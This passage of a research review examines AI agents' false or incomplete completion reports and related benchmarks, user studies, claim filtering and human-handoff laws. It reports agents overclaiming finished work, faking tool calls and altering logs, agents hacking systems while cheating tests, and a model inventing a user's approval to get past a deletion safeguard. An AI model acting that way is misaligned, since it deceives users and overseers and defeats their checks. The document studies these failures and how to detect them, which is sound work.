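But a list of unread files does not protect the user if the agent reads the other files carelessly. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 accurately described which groups of files it had only skimmed, but it did not report a disabled fraud alarm in a file it had opened. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that it had checked every line. OverclaimBench does not count such a claim as an overclaim if the agent opened the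 file, so its figures understate how often reports are false.

### Dividing the job among subagents

One possible remedy for unread files is to divide the reading. Many agents can start *subagents*, AI agents that each do part of the job and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

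| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Subagents improved the reviews and reduced the number of misleading reports by a third, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review still had a gap, agents disclosed it less often, and the total number of disclosures fell from 66 to 12.

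The misleading share rose mainly among the Claude models, from 65% to 88%. For the GPT models it was already about 95%. Perhaps the main agent passes on its subagents' claims without checking them, which Anthropic has acknowledged Claude Opus 5 can do. The comparison cannot establish this, because the reviews that stay incomplete with subagents may be harder, and any agent might be less forthcoming about those. With subagents, a user is more likely to get a complete review, but less likely to be told about the gaps in an incomplete one.

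### Progress reports during a task

OverclaimBench covers only final reports, but a person who takes over a case midway needs to know how far the agent has got. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested agents' progress reports during a task, using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They required the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning that it needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but still had work left, or had completed the task. They determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated telephone company's systems, not from anything the agent wrote.

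The table shows how often four generations of OpenAI models gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before acting | Midway | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The two newer models often or always wrapped their replies in a data format that the scoring program rejected, so GPT-6 Astra scored zero throughout. The table shows their scores from a second scoring with the wrapper removed. Software that expects one exact format would have received no usable reports from GPT-6 Astra.

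Most mistakes midway through a task understated progress. Among the five models that did worst at this point, 82–90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest indicated completion too early. Understating progress is also dangerous in a handoff. If an agent has paid a refund but reports that it is only ready to pay, the person who takes over may pay it again.

Researchers cannot choose when a report is due in ordinary conversations, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks that stop at fixed points. In one task, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent should report that work remains. At points like this, models often gave no report or carried out the next step instead. One model reported correctly at 97.4% of the checkpoints after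 completion but at only 8.2% of the earlier ones. Models gave wrong reports much less often than they left reports out, so a missing progress report does not mean that nothing has happened.

Twelve scripts are a small sample, even with 20 repetitions each. Most agents also do not have to produce the tag in normal use, and several of the models in StageIF are older or smaller. The results are better evidence that accuracy can change sharply during a task than of how often a current model misreports its progress.

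### Reporting "completed" after a handoff

Another StageIF experiment more closely resembles escalation. In both conditions, nine models had finished the first step of a task but not the second. When the agent had the tool for the second step and was responsible for it, the models wrongly reported the whole task as completed in 6.2% of replies. When Wang and colleagues removed the tool and added a note that another system would handle the step, false completion rose to 64.4%. It rose for all nine models, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

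Part of the increase came from models reporting more often, in 30.7% of replies in the first condition and 75.8% in the second. The reports also became less accurate, with about one in five falsely claiming completion in the first condition and 85% in the second. In a follow-up that tested the two changes separately on eight models, removing the tool and reassigning the step each tended to increase false claims of completion.

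The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. If so, they correctly reported that their own part was done, even though the user's request was not. This possibility, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, makes the result weaker evidence that the models were wrong about the state of the task.

The tau2-bench results show the opposite disagreement about what counts as completed. In 20 of its telecom tasks, the right action is to transfer the customer to a person, and the benchmark then counts the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra did not report completion at any of the 18 checkpoints after such a transfer, so it got all of them wrong. A customer still waiting for that person might well agree that the task was not complete. Without those checkpoints, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy after completion would be about 56% instead of 48%. It also never reported completion at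 the 42 other checkpoints where the customer had not yet written anything like "fixed" or "thanks", though waiting for confirmation may be sensible in customer service.

What an agent means when it says a task is done matters because software often acts on that statement. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used frameworks for building agents and found that 13 normally stop when the model signals them to. In one tau2-bench run, a model declared a task done when the customer's connection was at 27.5 megabits per second, and the software ended the session even though the goal was at least 200. If the same signal also closes a customer's case, an escalated refund could disappear from the list of open cases while it is still waiting for review.

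A company should therefore record separately whether the agent has finished its part, whether a person has accepted the case, and whether the customer's request is resolved. The agent can report the first, but the company should check that report against the agent's log. The other two should come from the case-tracking system. In the broadband example, the case would stay open until a reviewer had decided on the refund and someone had settled what happens to Friday's visit, whatever the agent wrote in its last message.

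### Whether training rewards the look of completion

Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing claim that the work is finished, both earn the same score, and the claim takes less effort. AI researchers use the term *specification gaming* for scoring well without doing the intended task.

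Overclaiming could also develop without any cheating in training. If the training tasks were short, the model may always have finished the work it reported, and so never had to learn the difference between finishing a job and saying it was finished. The overclaiming would appear only later, on a longer job such as one with 240 files. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

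*EnvOpt* (2026) describes an automatic grader that did not penalise a false report. An agent had to deliver audio clips and tried a route it did not yet have permission to use, so nothing arrived. It apologised for the error in one attempt but claimed to have delivered the clips in another. Both attempts later succeeded by an approved route and received full reward, because the grader checked only the final result.

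Language models used as graders can be misled more directly. They treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done, according to Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). In the paper's tests on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false reports of success accounted for 75.8% of failures among the kinds of agent that announce completion. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI has also attributed false claims by o3, an earlier model, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

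Smyth and colleagues did not test what caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench, and none of this evidence establishes that training did. In the *EnvOpt* example, the false report earned no more than the honest one, so the grader favored neither. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one graded on the final report alone and the other on the report and the tool record, and compare how often each copy overclaims.

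The evidence on task difficulty is also mixed. If agents overclaim to avoid effort, false claims should be more common on harder tasks. The evaluation group METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports more false success on easier ones, where agents announced completion after very little exploration. GPT-6 Astra tended not to report completion on tau2-bench, which also does not fit a general drive to appear finished.

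An agent may also simply be mistaken. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines agents that act in simulated physical environments and sometimes report success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may report success as the default way to end a session, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Ignorance is less likely in OverclaimBench, because the agent had access to its tool record, though a model can fail to consult a record in its context when it writes the report.

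### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The company reports that this reduced the problem. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

This suggests that the lesson from the training may be narrow. An agent that learns to admit that a tool is broken may not learn to admit that it skipped 60 files it could have read. The training may still have had some effect, but there is no version of the GPT-5.6 models without it for comparison.

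The size of the reward is also difficult to set. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report that appears complete, 0 if it catches a false claim, and r for an admission. If it catches a false claim with probability p, overclaiming earns 1 − p on average. Admission pays better only if

r > 1 − p

If the grader catches 30% of false claims, an admission must earn more than 0.7 points to beat a false claim. Finishing the job then earns less than 0.3 points more than admitting failure, so training may teach the agent to stop early and admit failure. If the grader catches 87%, an admission needs to earn only a little over 0.13 points, so finishing the job can still earn much more. Better checking therefore makes it possible to reward honest admissions without encouraging the agent to stop early.

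### Checking reports against the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of its work. Its instructions cover the common kinds of false claim the team had found, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program. The researchers compared FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra given the same material and a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

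| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

The comparison covers 2,356 claims from real programming sessions and treats the researchers' own judgements as the correct answers. Some false alarms occurred because the checker, FaithDetector, was too strict. For example, it objected to a claim that an installation had created a certain file because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it. If a company used FaithDetector in training, such alarms would penalise true statements.

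A simple count may be enough to check an agent's claims about how much it covered. The software could add "opened 28 of 40 files" to every report from its own log, without using another AI model. This would expose an agent that claimed to have read 240 proofs after opening one, but it would not show how carefully an agent had read the files it opened. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 proofs and claimed to have read them all, but it had received only 57% of the lines.

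Checking only whether the work succeeded can miss a false report. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong copy of a project had passed all 225 tests, and only comparing the requested destination with the actual one could show that "Done" was false.

Asking the agent again is not a reliable check either. When models had left out the progress tag, they answered a separate question about the state of the task correctly 98% of the time, although the correct answer was always that the agent needed more information. When models had wrongly reported completion, Wang and colleagues asked them the same question, and all 820 answers repeated that the task was completed.

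The agent must also be unable to alter the log, because if its reward depends on the log, it has an incentive to falsify the log as well as the report. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. Agents that expected someone to inspect their records experimented with altering them, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

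### Figures for newer models

Developers report improvement in newer models, but they rarely measure exactly what OverclaimBench measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This category includes overclaiming success along with other misbehaviour, so these figures are not overclaim rates. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may partly explain its lower rate of flagged misbehaviour.

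*CodeActionBench* (2026), a test in which agents write programs to control a robot, counts false claims of success. GPT-6 Astra made them in 3 of 20 failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 13 of 38. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance.

An agent's low rate of dishonest reports on one test may not carry over to another, so a company that wants to use an agent for long reviews should test it on that task. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of programming work in 4.6% of cases in Anthropic's own tests, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75%).

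Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, released as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model falsely claims less often than earlier models that it has completed a task. However, when it judges the harm to be low, it follows a company's standing instructions to assert something it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do.

Anthropic's monitoring also found a rare but serious kind of false report, about what a person had done. The software required a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and Claude Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. Fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs involved getting round restrictions in ways like this. A company that relies on human approval can prevent this particular workaround by requiring the person to approve the action directly in the software, where the agent cannot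 enter the answer.

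## How users judge a partial answer

An agent that hides a gap in its work may please the user more than one that admits it. Two experiments have measured how people rate replies that give them less than they wanted. Neither tested replies that name the part they leave out, so the results don't show how much users would mind such a reply.

### Five replies to the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied questions that an AI model might refuse for safety reasons. Each of 480 American participants judged eight replies. The questions were worded harmlessly, but participants were asked to imagine a motive for each one. For a question about recovering deleted messages from a phone, the motive was either to help a relative rescue family messages or to expose someone's private conversations.

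GPT-4o had written five replies to each question. A *direct refusal* declined without giving a reason, and an *explained refusal* included one. A *redirection* declined but offered related information. *Partial compliance* gave general information without the details needed to act on it, and *full compliance* answered the question. Each participant saw four full-compliance replies and one of each other kind, and rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7 right after reading it.

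The table shows the average ratings that follow from Zheng and colleagues' estimates.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

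Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points compared with a full answer, and a direct refusal lowered it by 3.45. Most customers have harmless reasons for what they ask, and for participants with a harmless motive, the published coefficients add up to slightly larger losses of 1.56 points for partial compliance and 3.94 for a direct refusal.

### A hidden gap that seemed transparent

The partial replies hid what they left out, so these results do not show that people like partial answers that disclose their gaps. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write deliberately vague or incomplete replies without mentioning refusal or limits, and they call the effect an "illusion of compliance". For example, someone who wanted to recover deleted messages might read a few general remarks about backups and never learn that the model was withholding the steps.

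Participants did notice that partial replies gave them less. They rated the chatbot's compliance 1.34 points lower for partial replies than for full ones, and 4.18 points lower for direct refusals. But when asked how open the chatbot seemed about what it chose to disclose, they rated partial replies about as highly as refusals that gave a reason. A company that used such ratings to check its chatbot's honesty could end up rewarding well-hidden omissions.

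The experiment had no version that gave the same general information as partial compliance and then added a sentence such as "I have left out the steps." The closest was redirection, which openly declined before offering something else. Its satisfaction rating was 1.33 points lower than that of partial compliance, but the redirections may also have contained less useful information, so this difference does not measure how disclosure alone affects satisfaction.

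People may also forgive a partial answer more easily when the system is unable to do the rest than when it refuses to. All of these replies held something back for safety, whereas the broadband company's system could not cancel the engineer's visit because it had no access to the calendar.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way of refusing. They found that models seldom use it and that reward models, the programs that score replies during training, often rank it last. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues later sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. Vague replies may be useful when the user really means harm, but a reward model that gave them high scores in general would also train a model to hide gaps in its answers from people with ordinary questions.

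### Two or four refusals in eighteen questions

Users may tire of a system that repeatedly declines to answer when it is unsure. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults an AI's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw an answer to every question. In the other four groups, the AI declined two or four of the questions, with or without a reason. When it gave a reason, it said that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

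Half of the answers that participants did receive were correct, and the other half were plausible but false. The researchers revealed this only at the end. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Questions declined | Correct answers | False answers | Declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
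| Four, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for declining raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when the AI declined two questions. When it declined four, the gain was 0.18 points, which chance could explain. Participants in that group saw each of the two reasons twice, so perhaps the reasons began to seem formulaic.

People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones (about 3.1 versus 3.9 out of 5). A rating of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many of them probably thought the false answers might be right, and the result doesn't show that they knowingly preferred falsehoods. They also had nothing to lose by accepting a false answer, unlike someone about to take a medicine.

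Refusals had little effect on overall opinions of the system. Participants rated it on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness and whether they intended to use it again. The version that never declined scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Refusals might lower ratings more for a more reliable system, since every version here gave false answers about as often as correct ones. Declining some questions also did not make the remaining answers seem more accurate, so designers should not expect users to give a system credit for caution.

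People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception, rating the version that never declined a question 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so a company that tried to please them by no longer declining questions would put them at greater risk.

Nahar and colleagues asked people about future use, which records an intention, but did not measure what they did with the answers. They cite two studies of behaviour. Kaate and colleagues found that AI-generated personas made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and that people who received a made-up answer were more likely to get the question wrong. Kim and colleagues found that wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a language model. A stated limit can therefore change what people do, but neither study tested a reply with one part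 missing.

### Why satisfaction is a poor target on its own

Taken together, these findings suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Users tend to give higher ratings to a smooth reply than to one that states its limits.
2. A gap that a user doesn't notice can harm that user.
3. A user can't mark a reply down for a gap they haven't noticed.

If all three are true, a company that trains or selects its system only for high ratings will tend to get one that hides gaps in its answers, including harmful ones.

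The first premise is the least certain. Its best support comes from Do and Geyer (2025). *Hide or Highlight* compared four ways of treating doubtful content in an answer: highlighting the doubtful parts, highlighting the reliable parts, removing the doubtful parts, or making them vaguer. The 148 participants trusted the answers more when the doubtful content was removed or made vaguer, and thought them no worse in quality. But Do and Geyer do not describe a version in which people were told that content had been removed.

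Visible marks can also increase trust. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that participants preferred answers in which colours showed how likely each phrase was to be accurate, trusted them more, and found them easier to check than plain text. The two results are compatible, because colours may work better than plain text but worse than removing the doubtful parts. The first premise is therefore a tendency that good design may weaken.

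The second premise holds only for gaps that matter. Leaving out one of six restaurant suggestions does no harm. The third is true when the reply appears, which is when both user studies collected their ratings of individual replies, but users may learn more later. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence labels and source labels with 5,151 people in *When Should I Trust This?*. The labels had a small effect on opinions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

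A company could therefore wait until the outcome is known before asking customers for a rating. A broadband customer who didn't mention the engineer on Monday would do so on Saturday. Later ratings would be an improvement, but they would work less well when the harm is rare or hard to trace.

### A medicine question without the warning

Suppose Daniel takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. He asks a chatbot what dose of ibuprofen to take for back pain and whether it is safe with warfarin. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The chatbot gives the usual adult dose, recommends taking it with food and doesn't mention warfarin.

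Daniel would probably rate this reply higher than a refusal to answer either question. We don't know whether he would also prefer it to a reply that openly left the warfarin question unanswered. The second premise clearly applies, since he could bleed. The third is less clear. Daniel asked about warfarin himself, so he may notice that the reply left that part out, but he may also take a friendly answer with a dose in it as a yes.

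Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of answers to medical questions regardless of how the answers were labelled. This general scepticism offers some protection, but it is more likely to make Daniel double-check the dose, which was correct, than look for a warning he never saw.

Later ratings would not solve the problem. If 1,000 people asked the same question and the 20 who came to harm later changed their ratings from 5 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.08 points. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, declining two questions with a reason lowered average satisfaction across all 18 replies by 0.16 points, from about 3.38 to about 3.21. Because that drop is larger, a company that compared averages would still choose the chatbot that left out the warning.

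User satisfaction remains useful for choosing between replies that are equally open about their gaps, such as when looking for the clearest wording. The company should check separately whether the reply covers every part of the request or identifies any part it leaves out.

Disclosure is not always enough, either. The interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin is well known, so a capable chatbot should warn Daniel about it. If it can't, the reply should begin by telling him not to take ibuprofen until a pharmacist has checked. The dose should come after that or be left out, because a reader in pain may stop reading at the dose.

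### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the February 2025 version, models should by default avoid lying by omission, which includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec.

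Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, deals more directly with incomplete help. The January 2026 version lets Claude decline part of a task without giving a reason, but Claude must be open about declining and not present a watered-down answer as its best effort. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere, even if the business running the chatbot has instructed it otherwise.

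Zheng and colleagues' partial replies would break Anthropic's rule because they were watered down on purpose without saying so. OpenAI's rule covers only what a model "deliberately" withholds, so a model that overlooks Daniel's second question does not break it, though the result for him is the same. Neither document guarantees what a model will do, as the many undisclosed gaps in reports by Claude and GPT models show.

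### Filtering a reply claim by claim

A gap can also arise after the model has written a complete answer, because one way to improve accuracy is to split the answer into separate claims, score each for reliability and delete the doubtful ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to choose the cut-off score so that the filtered answer is free of false claims with a chosen probability. The method uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a limit using earlier cases where the truth is known.

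Suppose that experts have checked nine earlier replies. For each reply, the company notes the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if every claim was true. In order, the nine scores are 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.83. The company accepts a 20% risk (α = 0.2) that a filtered reply still contains a false claim. The cut-off is the score in position

⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

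where n is the number of checked replies and the brackets mean rounding up. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) gives the same rule. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.62, and the system keeps only claims with a higher score.

The guarantee works because a new reply of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of ten positions relative to the nine old ones. Its highest-scoring false claim therefore has at least an 80% chance of scoring 0.62 or less, in which case the filter removes every false claim. If new questions differ from the old ones, the guarantee no longer holds.

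Now suppose that the chatbot's first draft for Daniel did include the warning. The scores are invented.

| Claim in the draft | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen reduces pain and inflammation | 0.97 | Kept |
| The usual adult dose is 200–400 mg, up to three times a day | 0.91 | Kept |
| It is best to take it with food | 0.78 | Kept |
| Taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | 0.58 | Deleted |

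A true claim can easily get a low score. If the score is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim, a warning that appears in 58 answers out of 100 gets 0.58. When the filter removes that warning, the system joins the remaining claims into a new reply. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) also describes this joining step. Every sentence Daniel reads is true, but the filter has made a complete answer incomplete, and nothing in the text shows that a warning was removed. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the false claims that remain, so even an empty reply would satisfy it.

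Later versions of the method handle claims that depend on each other. If a filter deletes "you paid twice in March" but keeps "so we owe you €100", the second claim loses its support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it rests on. This makes the remaining text more coherent but can leave larger gaps, because deleting a claim also removes everything built on it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* objects that the method requires knowing the true logical links between claims, which may not be available in practice.

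A company could prevent silent deletion by recording which part of the request each claim answers. If the filter deleted the last claim about warfarin, the software would mark the warfarin question as unanswered and either tell Daniel or pass the question to a pharmacist.

Warnings also need a lower cut-off than other claims, because deleting a true warning could put Daniel in hospital, while showing him a false one would only lead him to phone a pharmacist. More false warnings would appear, so the original guarantee would no longer cover the whole reply, but that is a reasonable trade-off for a medicine question.

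### A reply that marks each part

A good reply to the broadband customer's three requests might open with these two sentences before giving the details: "Friday's visit is still booked, and you will need to cancel it yourself. Your refund request is waiting for a colleague."

| Your request | Status | Answer or reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel Friday's visit | Not attempted | We cannot open the contractor's calendar | Phone the contractor before Thursday at 17:00 |
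| Refund €100 | Passed to a person | You made two payments in March, but one may have been for a router | You are third in line, and we will email you the decision |
| Contract end date | Answered | 14 March 2027, from section 2 of your contract | None |

The visit comes first because the customer has to act on it. The software should fill in the status column from its own log.

The evidence is strongest for giving a short reason. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, explained refusals scored 0.77 points higher on satisfaction than direct ones and 1.53 points higher on transparency. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit fades when a system declines often, so good explanations would probably not help much if most of the customer's requests came back as "not attempted".

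Some evidence supports showing users where an answer came from. Most of the 1,000 American AI users in Warren and colleagues' survey checked AI answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. Unlike a fluent explanation, a pointer to section 2 of the contract lets the customer check the date.

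The reply deliberately leaves out confidence percentages. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, some took such a figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. It would be even harder for a customer to tell from "67% complete" that an engineer was still coming.

The evidence for the other features is weaker. Do and colleagues' colour-coding suggests that people appreciate marks on each part of a reply, but the colours showed likely accuracy, not whether anyone had done the work. The case for showing users their place in line rests on the small laboratory study of handoffs that recommended telling customers about the queue. The closest evidence for including a next step is that redirection scored 0.71 points higher on satisfaction than a direct refusal, but it offered related information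 rather than a way to get the original request done. The order of the rows is based on common sense.

No study has directly tested the most important feature, naming the gap. Kagan and colleagues found that people were somewhat more willing to choose a bot that admitted failure when waits were short, but that bot either solved the whole problem or none of it. Researchers could test naming the gap in a laboratory, without a real engineer's visit. Participants would play the broadband customer and receive the same reply with or without the row about Friday's visit. The main measure would be the share who then tried to cancel the visit. Researchers would also measure satisfaction before and after participants learned what happened on Friday. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an increase from 40% to 60% in the share trying to cancel.

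## Rules that require a route to a person

Telling a customer that a colleague will look at their refund helps only if a colleague actually does. Companies have mostly decided for themselves how customers get from an automated system to a person, and many customers say in surveys that they struggle to reach one. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to regulate this handoff.

### New York City's proposal

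On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps sending customers to menus or answers that don't help. Businesses would have to disclose that the system is automated, let customers talk to a person instead, and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

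According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, a blog by Markus Brinsa, the rules would cover old phone menus as well as AI chatbots and would require a single step for reaching a person, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent". The customer would then join a queue and learn roughly how long the wait will be. When no employee is free, or the queue is unreasonably long, a business could instead tell customers when staff will be on duty, promise a callback within a stated time, or direct them to an email address, text line, phone number, live chat or contact form.

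An alternative to speaking with a person can be enough. One person who commented on the proposal had shouted at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message, and wanted only a voicemail inbox. But the list of alternatives also includes an email address, which is of little use if nobody reads the messages.

If a business uses an automated system and offers no route to a person, the city would presume that it is engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable practice. The presumption is *rebuttable*, meaning the business can defeat it with evidence. The business would have to show that its system was acceptable without a route to a person, whereas normally the city would have to prove that the system had trapped customers.

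Businesses would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including how many automated interactions were resolved without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa points out that a company that looks only at figures like the first can mistake customers who gave up for customers it helped. The second would reveal some of those failures, but not the customers who never came back.

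The proposal is not yet in force. Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) reports that the public can comment until December. The city discussed the proposal in the same announcement as a rule on cancelling subscriptions, which has taken effect.

According to Sundaram, the city calls its proposal the first of its kind in the country, but this is true only in a narrow sense because California's governor had signed a law granting a similar right three weeks earlier.

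### Time limits in California and Spain

California's AB 1609 applies from 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to either connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer is connected, the business must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and all the waits together to one hour.

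The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law also exempts hospitals, including their billing and appointment lines, and credit reporting agencies. These exemptions are surprising because *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version, lists healthcare and disputed debts among the matters in which endless automated replies do the most harm.

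Spain's Law 10/2025, of 26 December 2025, sets a stricter limit for phone calls. It covers suppliers of basic services, such as energy, water and telecoms, and other large companies. These companies may not rely solely on answering machines or similar systems, and they must answer 95% of calls for personal service within three minutes. The law gave companies a year to adapt, so these duties apply from late December 2026.

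The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would let callers ask for a transfer to a human agent located in the United States. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### A customer who waits 40 minutes and gives up

Suppose a company charges a customer twice, and at 10:00 the customer asks a chatbot to let them talk to a person. They join a queue and give up at 10:40.

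New York's proposed presumption would not apply, because the company offered a route to a person. The city could still argue that 40 minutes is not "timely", but it would have to persuade a court or tribunal without a fixed limit to cite. The required logs would help the city's case. Brinsa reports that they distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only entered a queue, so this customer would not count as having reached anyone. The logs would also need to record when the customer joined and left the queue to show how long the wait was.

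The company missed California's 15-minute target but may not have broken the law. If it offered an appointment for the next morning and the customer preferred to wait, it probably complied. It also has a defense if it can show that it used "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to meet the target. Only a public prosecutor, not the customer, can sue under this law, for up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

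California's AB 1609 sets a time limit but requires no records of waits or abandoned requests, so a prosecutor may find it hard to learn about such cases. One commenter on Slashdot predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then claim that the customer hadn't picked up. New York's proposal would require records but set no time limit, and a regulator needs both to enforce a limit on handoff delay.

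Spain's limit applies to a company's calls as a group. A company that answers 950 of 1,000 calls within three minutes meets the 95% target, even if the other 50 callers wait 40 minutes. Such a target prevents long waits from becoming normal but does not protect each caller.

Any measure based on a group of calls also depends on how the company counts people who give up. Suppose that of 1,000 customers who ask for a person, 800 get one after 5 minutes, 100 get one after 30 minutes, and 100 give up after 40.

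| Measure | Answered requests only | All requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 7.8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Share answered within 15 minutes | 89% | 80% |

Leaving out abandoned requests also rewards worse service. If the 100 customers who waited 30 minutes had given up too, the average wait for answered requests would fall to 5 minutes and the share answered within 15 minutes would rise to 100%. A legal measure should count the wait from when the customer asks for a person, and treat anyone who leaves after the limit as a missed target.

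### Human oversight in European law

Two better-known European rules also require human involvement, but in different situations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as automatically refusing a loan. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person affected can obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

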